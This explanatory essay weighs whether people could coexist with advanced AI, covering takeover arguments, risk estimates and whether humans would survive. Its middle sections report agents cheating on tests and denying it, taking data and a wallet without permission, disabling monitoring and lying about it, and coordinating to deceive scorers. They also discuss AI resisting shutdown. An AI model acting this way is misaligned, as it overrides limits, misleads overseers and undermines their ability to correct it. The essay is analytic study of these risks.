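# Can humanity coexist with advanced AI? Takeover, coexistence, and the weighing of risk against reward

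## What takeover and coexistence mean

Writers have imagined for more than 150 years that people would share the world with machines more capable than themselves. Samuel Butler, an English novelist, conjectured in 1863 that machines would come to rule people and look after them, much as people look after horses and dogs. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", manufactured workers revolt. AI developers now plan for systems that outdo people at most intellectual work, and researchers disagree about whether people could live beside such systems and keep a say in their own future. Some expect AI to take control. Others think that trade, law or mutual need could keep people and AI at peace. Still others worry less about AI seizing power than about people slowly handing it over.

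*Advanced AI* is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including planning and research. Some developers set a higher standard. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and able to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analysis from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quotes this description.

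*Superintelligence*, further up the same scale, is AI far more capable than the best people at virtually every intellectual task. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses nearly the same definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes several ways a machine could reach this level. It might think as people do but much faster, since a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second and an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. It might also consist of many human-level minds working closely together, or it might think better than people do. Both terms describe what a system can do, so a superintelligence need not be conscious or have feelings.

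*Misalignment* is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or the public want it to pursue. It does not require malice. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program, because it is pursuing a passing score while its users want working software. Developers and the public can also want different things, so a system that faithfully serves its developers may still work against the public.

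*Takeover* means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will, whether or not people survive. AI systems can behave alarmingly without taking over. During a test at OpenAI in summer 2026, AI agents got onto the internet and hacked another company's servers for days. The agents were misaligned, but this was not a takeover because they controlled only some servers. Takeover also doesn't require robots or open war. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the most damaging people in history were not the physically strongest, but used words to win others over. An AI system with internet access could also persuade people on a large scale, as well as spread copies of itself and gather money.

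*Disempowerment* is people's lasting loss of influence over what happens to them. A takeover would cause it by force or trickery. It could also happen without a takeover, if companies, governments and voters hand one decision after another to AI because AI decides better or more cheaply. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment.

*Coexistence* is a lasting state in which people survive, live decently and keep real influence over their own affairs while advanced AI exists. A truce that collapses after ten years would not qualify. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would not qualify either, even if it were good for people, because there would be no advanced AI.

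People's survival and influence both depend on *human ecosystems*, meaning the economies, institutions, cultures and natural surroundings that support their lives. Most people affect events indirectly, through their work, purchases, votes and lawsuits, and they stay alive because farms and power grids keep working and the climate stays tolerable. AI could therefore ruin people without attacking anyone, for instance by taking over the land and energy that food production needs. It could also keep everyone healthy while parliaments and courts continued to meet but lost their real power.

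### Survival and influence are separate questions

Possible outcomes differ in whether people survive and whether they keep influence, and the answer to one question does not settle the other. People could survive without influence, like animals in a zoo. They could also die out while keeping control until the end. For example, a government might order the use of an AI-designed weapon that kills everyone, without any AI system overruling anyone. Or people might willingly leave the world to machines they regard as their children. The physicist Max Tegmark includes a similar scenario, called "descendants", among the twelve futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017).

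The separation matters for weighing arguments because evidence that AI systems would seek control is not yet evidence that they would kill anyone. Even if AI were shown to find living people useful, those people might still have no say.

| Outcome | Do people survive? | Do they keep influence? | A version in Tegmark's book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No, or only until the end | "Conquerors": AI treats people as a threat or a nuisance and kills them |
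| Survival under AI rule | Yes, though perhaps only some | No | "Zookeepers": AI keeps a small number of people alive |
| AI under human control | Yes | Yes, for whoever holds the controls | "Enslaved god": people confine a superintelligence and use its inventions |
| Negotiated balance of power | Yes | Yes, shared with AI | "Libertarian utopia": property rights keep the peace between people and machines |
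| Merger of people and machines | Depends on who counts as a person | Depends on who counts as a person | Cyborgs and uploaded minds, living alongside others in the "libertarian utopia" |

Several of these outcomes could turn into others. People who confine a superintelligence have to resist its attempts to talk its way out, which gets harder the cleverer the system is. A balance of power resting on property rights lasts only while the strongest machines lack the means or the motive to take what people own. Merger is hard to classify as survival or extinction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the distinction between human and machine to disappear. In a world of digital copies of people's minds, humanity would have survived if each copy is the person it was made from, but would have gone extinct without anyone noticing if the copies are only good imitations. Evidence about AI capabilities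 can't settle which reading is right, because they differ over what a person is.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a superintelligence governs the whole world and nobody can remove it. It has abolished disease and poverty. It forbids people to harm one another, make weapons, evade its surveillance or build a rival, but otherwise lets each region make its own laws. Tegmark describes a ruler like this, the "benevolent dictator". Its subjects survive, live very well and make many choices about their daily lives, but this is not coexistence, however the AI came to power, because they cannot change the ruler or its global rules. If the AI gained this position against their will, that was a takeover, even if it was gentle. If they voted for it, it was not a takeover on the day of the vote, but their grandchildren, who never voted and cannot repeal the decision, have no more influence over the AI than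 if it had taken power against their will.

Whether people should object to a benevolent AI ruler depends on why they value influence. Someone who values it only as a way to protect welfare has little reason to object to a ruler that protects welfare better. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, came near this view in 2015 when he said that a robot takeover would be good for the human race, with people as pampered pets. Someone who values self-government for its own sake will object even to a ruler that never errs. Both can share a more troubling objection, which is that the ruler's kindness might not last, or its idea of a good life might be wrong, and people would then have no remedy. Bostrom argues that an AI system's ethics should improve on present norms, as present norms improve on those of the age of slavery. The computer scientist Ernest Davis would feel safer with a superintelligence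 that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that decided for itself what is moral.

An AI that controls only a narrow area is harder to classify. Tegmark's "gatekeeper" stops anyone from creating a rival superintelligence and leaves people to run nearly everything else. This can reasonably count as coexistence, although people permanently lose the ability to decide whether to build another superintelligence.

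Suppose no AI system seizes power. AI runs the companies, drafts the laws and decides the court cases because it does these jobs better than people, and people live comfortably on dividends or on rent from land they lease to machines. Elections continue, but no vote changes any policy. This is not a takeover, because nobody has acted against anyone's will. If it lasts, however, it is disempowerment and therefore not coexistence either.

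Writers disagree about this comfortable population because delegating power and losing it look alike from outside. People have only delegated their power if they could take their decisions back should they come to want them, just as a shareholder who never attends a meeting still has a vote. To do so, they would have to find out that something had gone wrong, enough of them would have to still understand the work, and the machines would have to comply. People's impression that they are in charge is poor evidence that they are. In another of Tegmark's futures, a "protector god" secretly steers events while people believe that they are steering them.

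In the remaining case, AI does exactly what its owners tell it, and a few people use it to police, outproduce and outfight everyone else. This is not an AI takeover, because no AI system has gained control for itself, and from the owners' side there is no misalignment. But most of humanity has lost its influence. Coexistence requires that people in general keep a say, not just some of them, so this outcome is not coexistence either.

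Making AI more obedient to its operator lowers the risk of takeover, but it can also increase what the operator is able to do to other people. A writer who asks only whether humans or machines are in charge will classify this case as tyranny and leave it to political science. That division of labour is defensible, but it hides the conflict between remedies. Thomas Dietterich, a past president of the main scholarly association for AI, once said of machines that they "are our slaves". In this case, the danger to other people depends on who "we" are.

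### AI in December 2026

By late 2026, AI was better than skilled people at some intellectual work and worse at other work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with a "time horizon", the time people need for software tasks that an AI system has a 50 percent chance of solving (Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). After METR updated its measurements in November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the strongest models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse at work that needs judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2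 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Inside OpenAI, agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). The results are worse when the agents have to be dependable. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared a horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmarks, with OpenAI's internal data. The benchmark figure was 133 times as long, which puts OpenAI's own figure at about 12 minutes.

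AI also does a growing share of the research that produces better AI. METR, with access to internal data, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days and a goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, with people still setting the priorities. Barring a deliberate slowdown, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project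 think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive sooner, in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group's dates have moved in both directions within a year. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, but three months after that, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such forecasts are good evidence that informed people take the arrival of advanced AI within a few years seriously, but they can't tell us with much confidence which year it will arrive.

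### What will happen, what is worth risking, and how people present it

Public debate often mixes three questions: what will happen, what would be worth risking, and how people present the matter. Within a few lines, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI will be able to replace human researchers in 2027 and call it urgent to pause or slow development. Events will prove the forecast right or wrong. The recommendation also needs a judgement about how bad a loss of control would be, what would be lost by delaying, and whose losses count. Two people who both put the chance of takeover at 10 percent can disagree completely about whether to proceed, so researchers' probability estimates cannot settle the matter alone. Descriptions of progress and recommendations about it can also diverge within one company. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI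 described its faster research over the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the growing dangers and called on AI companies to slow down.

A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some of its features, such as danger or opportunity, over others. The technology site TechRadar gave Udinmwen's article two headlines. One was "AI agents now finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks without human help"; in the other, the agents "stumble on core software engineering". Both describe the same measurements from OpenAI, but could leave a reader who saw only one of them impressed or reassured. Experiments can measure how much framing changes opinions and decisions, but they can't show whether AI will take control or how much risk of a takeover its benefits could justify.

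## The argument that advanced AI would take control

People who expect a takeover rarely claim that AI systems will hate anyone. They argue that a sufficiently capable system would have practical reasons to take control, almost whatever it was trying to achieve. The argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build AI that can outcompete people for power.
2. This AI will pursue goals that reach far into the future.
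3. Its goals will differ from what people want.
4. Most such goals give it reason to gather resources and avoid correction.
5. If it tries to take control, it will succeed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, is highly confident in all five premises. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in soon and forcefully. The five premises themselves lead only to a takeover, which would not necessarily cause extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, make the same case as MIRI to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their central claim is that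 people lose control of superhuman AI by default. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith is much less certain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he gave each step of a similar argument a probability and arrived at about 5 percent by 2070.

### AI that can outcompete people

MIRI's main reason for the first premise is that AI progress does not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go, learned without any record of human games, and played better than any person after three days. Engineers can also enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow. Carlsmith's version of the argument requires less than superintelligence, only AI that outperforms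 the best people at some of the tasks that bring power today, such as research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.

Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide to do with forests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the risk that people who build something more intelligent than themselves will end up in the gorillas' position.

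Carlsmith, who discusses the same comparison with chimpanzees, finds it suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A lone, uneducated person would fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human power depends heavily on culture and technology. Neither point is very reassuring about AI, which learns from human culture and can use human technology from the start. A more serious weakness in the analogy is that developers choose how to train an AI system, what to test and where to use it, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. The gorillas' fate is therefore weak evidence about AI unless developers turn out to have poor control over training.

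Go is also an easy case for a computer because it has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games, all of which politics and business lack. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or persuading people to act against their own interests. AI's weaker results on work that needs judgement are consistent with this prediction. But a system could be mediocre at politics and still gain a great deal of power through hacking, research and money. AI's recent progress also makes this premise look much more plausible than it did in 2021, when Carlsmith gave only a 65 percent chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070.

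### Goals that reach far into the future

MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing goals. A system that works on a project for a month has to notice when a plan fails and find another way to the same result. AI companies are training their systems to do this because customers will pay for it. "Goal" here describes how a system behaves, whether or not it has desires. A chess program pursues victory in the sense that it answers each of its opponent's moves with one that makes winning more likely.

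The best objection is that trained systems need not pursue any goal single-mindedly. Training gives a language model many habits for different situations, including asking for permission and stopping. An agent that spends a week writing a program and then stops has pursued a goal for a week, but that is no evidence that it would act to change what the world looks like in ten years. Companies might also divide work among many specialised systems, none of which makes broad plans. Carlsmith left a 20 percent chance that there would be no strong incentive to build AI that plans and understands power, mainly because of this possibility.

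Carlsmith's argument requires only that a system makes plans and has a realistic picture of how power would help it carry them out, not that it maximises a single quantity. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* adds that systems with some tendency to pursue goals may develop a stronger one over time. The usual reasoning is that conflicting aims waste effort, so a system that becomes more consistent achieves more. Companies also want AI for jobs with no natural end, such as running a business or a research programme.

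These replies make long-run goals plausible but not inevitable. A system could have long-run goals but never pursue them against people's wishes, because it has a much stronger habit of deferring to people. Whether that habit would hold in a much more capable system depends on how well training works.

### Goals that differ from what people want

Developers adjust a modern AI system by trial and error until its behavior scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Many different goals could produce the same good scores. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares illustrated the problem with human evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily because of the foods available to them, but the same taste now draws people to Oreos and Doritos. The small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large when technology changed, and Soares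 expects AI that is helpful today to change in a similar way.

Trainers also reward the wrong things by mistake. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* explains that people who judge an AI system's answers are sometimes misinformed, so they mark down accurate answers and reward deceptive ones. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a simpler version of this problem, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

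MIRI goes further in *The problem* (2025), a version of the statement for the web forum LessWrong, and argues that most states of the world a superintelligence might try to bring about are incompatible with human life. Not knowing what the system will want is therefore no reason to think that a good outcome is as likely as a bad one. AI Impacts notes that nobody has a usable description of even one person's goals. Some goals would keep an AI system's behaviour within tight limits, but systems with such goals would probably be less valuable.

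But training starts from human writing and favours good behaviour, so it does not pick goals at random from all possible ones. Developers can also inspect the result and try again, which evolution never did. Carlsmith added that a system's goals can be imperfect as long as it does not seek power in the situations it actually meets, and developers can limit both its abilities and those situations. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He gave a 40 percent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still looked attractive to use.

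The reply is that training can only discourage what graders notice. A system that can tell a test from real use could behave well in every test and differently afterwards. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore lists a precondition for the argument, which is that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Yudkowsky and Soares compare making AI safe to sending a probe to another planet. Steven Adler explains in a review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere before a landing, and that the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its makers had not anticipated the conditions it would meet.

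Tests of AI agents in 2026 give some evidence about how often training goes wrong. They mostly measure *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a good score through a loophole instead of doing the task properly. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In December the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models on 25 ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for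 Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Cheating rates differ between models, which is evidence against the idea that current methods inevitably produce models that cheat. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5, so developers seem able to reduce the problem. The estimates are rough, though. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so models that score a few points apart may not really differ. A low score could also mean that a model has learned to recognise tests, although Gray Swan keeps its tasks private to stop developers from training on them.

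Cheating on a task is a form of misalignment, but it isn't evidence that a model plans to take control. The worry is that a habit of cheating learned in one setting may lead to worse behavior in others. Faisal reports research from Anthropic in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. Outside the laboratory the evidence is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want* collects 3,607 user complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier put 43.4 percent of them under "overeagerness" and rated 3.4 percent as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people seldom post about an agent that did as they asked, so the collection shows which failures users notice but not how common they are.

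### Reasons to gather resources and avoid correction

An *instrumental goal* is something sought because it helps with many other aims. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares such goals to fuel, which almost all drivers need to stop for, whatever their destination. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the point about AI in 2008, and the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) concluded that superintelligent systems would, by default, have reason to acquire resources that people are using.

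The same reasoning applies to avoiding correction. Take a system that is trying to make a company as profitable as possible. It can no longer raise profits if its operators switch it off, and it will stop trying to if they retrain it to care about something else. Both outcomes are bad for its present goal, so it has some reason to prevent them. It does not need to fear death, enjoy power or wish anyone harm. Carlsmith thinks this makes the danger different in kind from an industrial accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to contain it.

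An AI system could have a reason to take control without having enough reason to try. Owning a plantation would give a coffee drinker a more secure supply, but almost no coffee drinkers try to get one because it isn't worth the trouble. Similarly, an AI system with a modest or short-term goal would gain little from controlling the world and would risk a lot by trying. Its goals might also include rules about how it acts, such as not deceiving people. Moreover, a claim about most possible goals is weak evidence about the goals that training actually produces.

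Defenders of the premise reply that seeking power takes less effort and carries less risk as a system becomes more capable. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, because openly seeking power would not yet be worth the risk of being caught. Good behaviour by a weak system is therefore limited evidence about a strong one. This reply makes the premise hard to refute but gives no reason to believe it, since a system waiting for its chance would look the same as one with no interest in power. Cases in which AI agents get around human oversight are more informative.

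Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 such incidents published by OpenAI by mid-October, most of them from May or June. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. In its written reasoning, the agent asked several times whether this was ethical. Another agent needed to pay for something and used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, having reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". Both agents acquired resources without permission to finish a task, as the idea of instrumental goals predicts. But nothing in the reports suggests that either agent wanted the resources for anything beyond that task.

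Two cases from October more closely resemble an AI avoiding correction. In one, an agent repairing software turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. In the other, an agent removed a program's monitoring while moving it to a new system, then told the user it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring.

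An over-eager agent would remove a monitor whenever it seemed to be in the way of the job, whereas an agent evading oversight would remove it more often when it had something to hide. OpenAI is developing tests for the second tendency. Until it has results, the false denial is the most worrying detail, because eagerness to follow instructions does not obviously explain it. However, AI systems also make false statements about their own work by mistake.

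Many of the incidents also have a less dramatic explanation. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, argues that OpenAI's agents probably cheated because earlier training had rewarded cheating, which happens when a scoring program fails to detect it. Forlini reports that in the hospital-data case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct. Agents trained like this could break rules out of habit, without any reasoning about the value of power. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), the technology writer Glyn Moody similarly objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and obscures other issues. Habit would be easier to fix than strategy, but an agent that habitually gets past restrictions can cause serious damage without a plan.

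### Whether an attempt would succeed

MIRI expects superintelligence to surpass people in economic, scientific and military ability, leaving people little means to resist. Carlsmith describes more ordinary routes to power. An AI system could gather money, persuade people, hire workers, develop new technology and coordinate with its own copies. Much of this could be peaceful and even useful to customers. In 2026, AI agents have already coordinated in ways nobody authorised. Faisal reports that before the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive the program scoring their test. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (2026) that agents running on both companies' models also took unauthorised actions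 online in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Moody adds that these agents invented human identities to manipulate people.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed case that people would keep control. They expect AI to be transformative, but over decades, as electricity was. A new AI method first has to become a product, and then companies, hospitals and governments have to change how they work to use it. This is slow where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations demand evidence and regulators set limits. An AI system would therefore have to perform well in many minor roles before anyone gave it an important one, and a system that pursued its instructions in absurd or harmful ways would fail long before then. People could also rely on methods already used to control other powerful technologies, such as audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. Narayanan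 and Kapoor think more and more human work will consist of supervising AI.

Their account describes how AI gains power when institutions hand it over, but an AI system might also gain power that nobody gave it. The companies that build the most capable systems are the first to use them, and they do not have to wait for hospitals or regulators. Oversight at these companies has been slow. In October, OpenAI disclosed four incidents from June, three of which it had not discovered until August or September. It did discover them, though, and then blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring. None of the incidents was an attempt to gain lasting control over people, so they are better evidence of how long misbehaviour can go unnoticed than of whether a serious attempt would succeed.

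Carlsmith expects more failures of this kind, possibly much worse ones, and thinks people could respond with recalls, laws and international agreements. After several nuclear accidents, for example, countries such as the United States built far less nuclear power than they might have. But he thinks this process could fail, because safety measures that cost money or make a system less capable put careful companies at a disadvantage, and because a fix may remove the visible failures without removing their cause.

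Much therefore depends on how fast AI improves after it reaches human level. If superintelligence arrived within weeks, people would have almost no chance to learn from earlier failures. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The problem* objected that MIRI's case depends heavily on such speed, and that the likelihood of a takeover would be far harder to judge if there were a period of about three years with near-human AI. According to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the book's main thesis is also unproven, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. AI is doing a growing share of AI research, which makes a short period between human-level AI and superintelligence more plausible than it was in 2021, but nobody has shown that it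 would last only weeks.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps, which do not exactly match the five premises, and estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that all six are true by 2070.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
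| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive versions that would | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

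The last step is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be, so the figure closest to the chance of a takeover is 5.4 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He had never claimed much precision, and his central estimate had moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Using low and high values for the steps gave results from about 1 to about 40 percent.

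Yudkowsky has criticised this way of estimating as the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so an author can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by adding steps. Six steps at 80 percent each multiply to 26 percent, and ten to 11 percent. People also find it hard to estimate a step as if the earlier ones had already happened. In a world where misaligned AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, alignment has probably proved hard and governments have probably responded badly, which should raise the estimate for the next step. Finally, a catastrophe could happen without some of the steps. Carlsmith accepted this last point and would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate for it.

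He replied that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do require many conditions. He also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again came to about 5 percent. He admitted that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

The number of steps explains little of the difference between Carlsmith's estimate and MIRI's. Five premises must average about 98 percent each to give a result above 90 percent. MIRI does not calculate its estimate this way, but it regards wrong goals as very likely and superintelligence with wrong goals as lethal. Carlsmith gave only 40 percent each to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones and to the damage growing into a complete loss of human power. Raising those two figures to 60 percent and the one for trillion-dollar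 damage to 80 percent gives an overall estimate of 14 percent.

Events since 2021 are mostly relevant to the first two steps, that companies can build such systems and that they will want to. If both are treated as certain, Carlsmith's other four figures multiply to just under 10 percent. AI progress alone would then nearly double the original result, even without new evidence about alignment.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

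In late 2023 AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the survey and its critics. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading conferences, and 2,778 took part. Half of those who answered gave a probability of 5 percent or more that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Because the question combined extinction with disempowerment, we can't know from the answers which of the two the researchers feared.

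Thomas Dietterich read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He complained that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build a machine better than a human at every possible task, which not every researcher took for granted. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who did take part, later regretted it because the survey never specified how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

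Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, answered that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider the risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should cover the question. The results support her, since a worry shared by so many published researchers is hard to dismiss as a fringe view, but they are much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Only about one in seven of those invited replied, and they did so before the AI agents of 2026 existed. Dietterich doubted that most of them had analyzed the risk carefully, and respondents were not asked to give reasons for their predictions.

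## Whether people would survive an AI takeover

An AI that took control would not necessarily kill anyone. Researchers who fear a takeover disagree about what would happen once it had succeeded and people had nothing left to offer the AI or threaten it with. MIRI expects everyone to die, while some others think about half of humanity would live.

How much it matters whether people would survive depends on what one values. In the discussion under his essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares says that he is mostly focused on making the future of the universe wonderful, so he would consider a takeover a disaster even if people survived it. One of his critics replies that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die, and that telling them death is almost certain would be deceptive if it is not.

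### How people might die

Soares's essay is about AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such a system could use the energy in living things, and its industry could make the Earth uninhabitable. For example, it might surround the Sun with solar collectors to capture all its light (a Dyson sphere), and the Earth would freeze. In a reply to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks it more plausible that very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate first.

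Soares compares people's position with that of horses. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and those that remain are alive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI indifferent to people would have no such reason to keep them.

An AI might also kill people because they are a threat. People who have built one superintelligence could build another that might seriously rival the first. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever as they tried to evade surveillance. Christiano agrees that this is plausible for fairly weak AI, but not for very powerful AI. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from people.

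People could also die in the struggle for control. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die out after a takeover. A system that controls everything would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days to protect people, but a system racing a rival could lose most of what it is competing for. Soares doubts that such a race would last long, because he expects one system to gain a decisive lead quickly.

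The history of coups gives some reason to expect less killing. In the LessWrong comments on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the piece, pointed out that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, because killing many people provokes resistance. Several readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas AI might not need one. Greenblatt answered that AI could build up power gradually, and that early mass killing would only add risk. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that the most dangerous AI would be only just strong enough to win, because missiles, sabotage and rival AI could still threaten it, while a much stronger system could ignore them.

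### What it would cost to spare people

The usual argument for survival is that space is large and people need very little of it. Imagine a sphere around the Sun with a radius equal to the Earth's distance from it. All the Sun's light passes through this sphere, and the Earth blocks a disc of it. If R is the Earth's radius (6,370 kilometres) and d is its distance from the Sun (149.6 million kilometres), the Earth's share of the light is

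πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. AI could therefore leave a gap in its solar collectors for the Earth and still have more than 99.9999999 percent of the Sun's output. People's bodies use even less. At about 100 watts each, eight billion people run on 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although growing their food takes much more light than that.

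AI would probably lose more from delay than from lost sunlight. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are moving out of reach, so a system trying to reach as many as possible would lose some by starting late. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably slow AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything AI could eventually use. Christiano estimates it at between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and Christiano notes that people would pay much more than that for all sorts of causes, including respect for gods they don't believe in.

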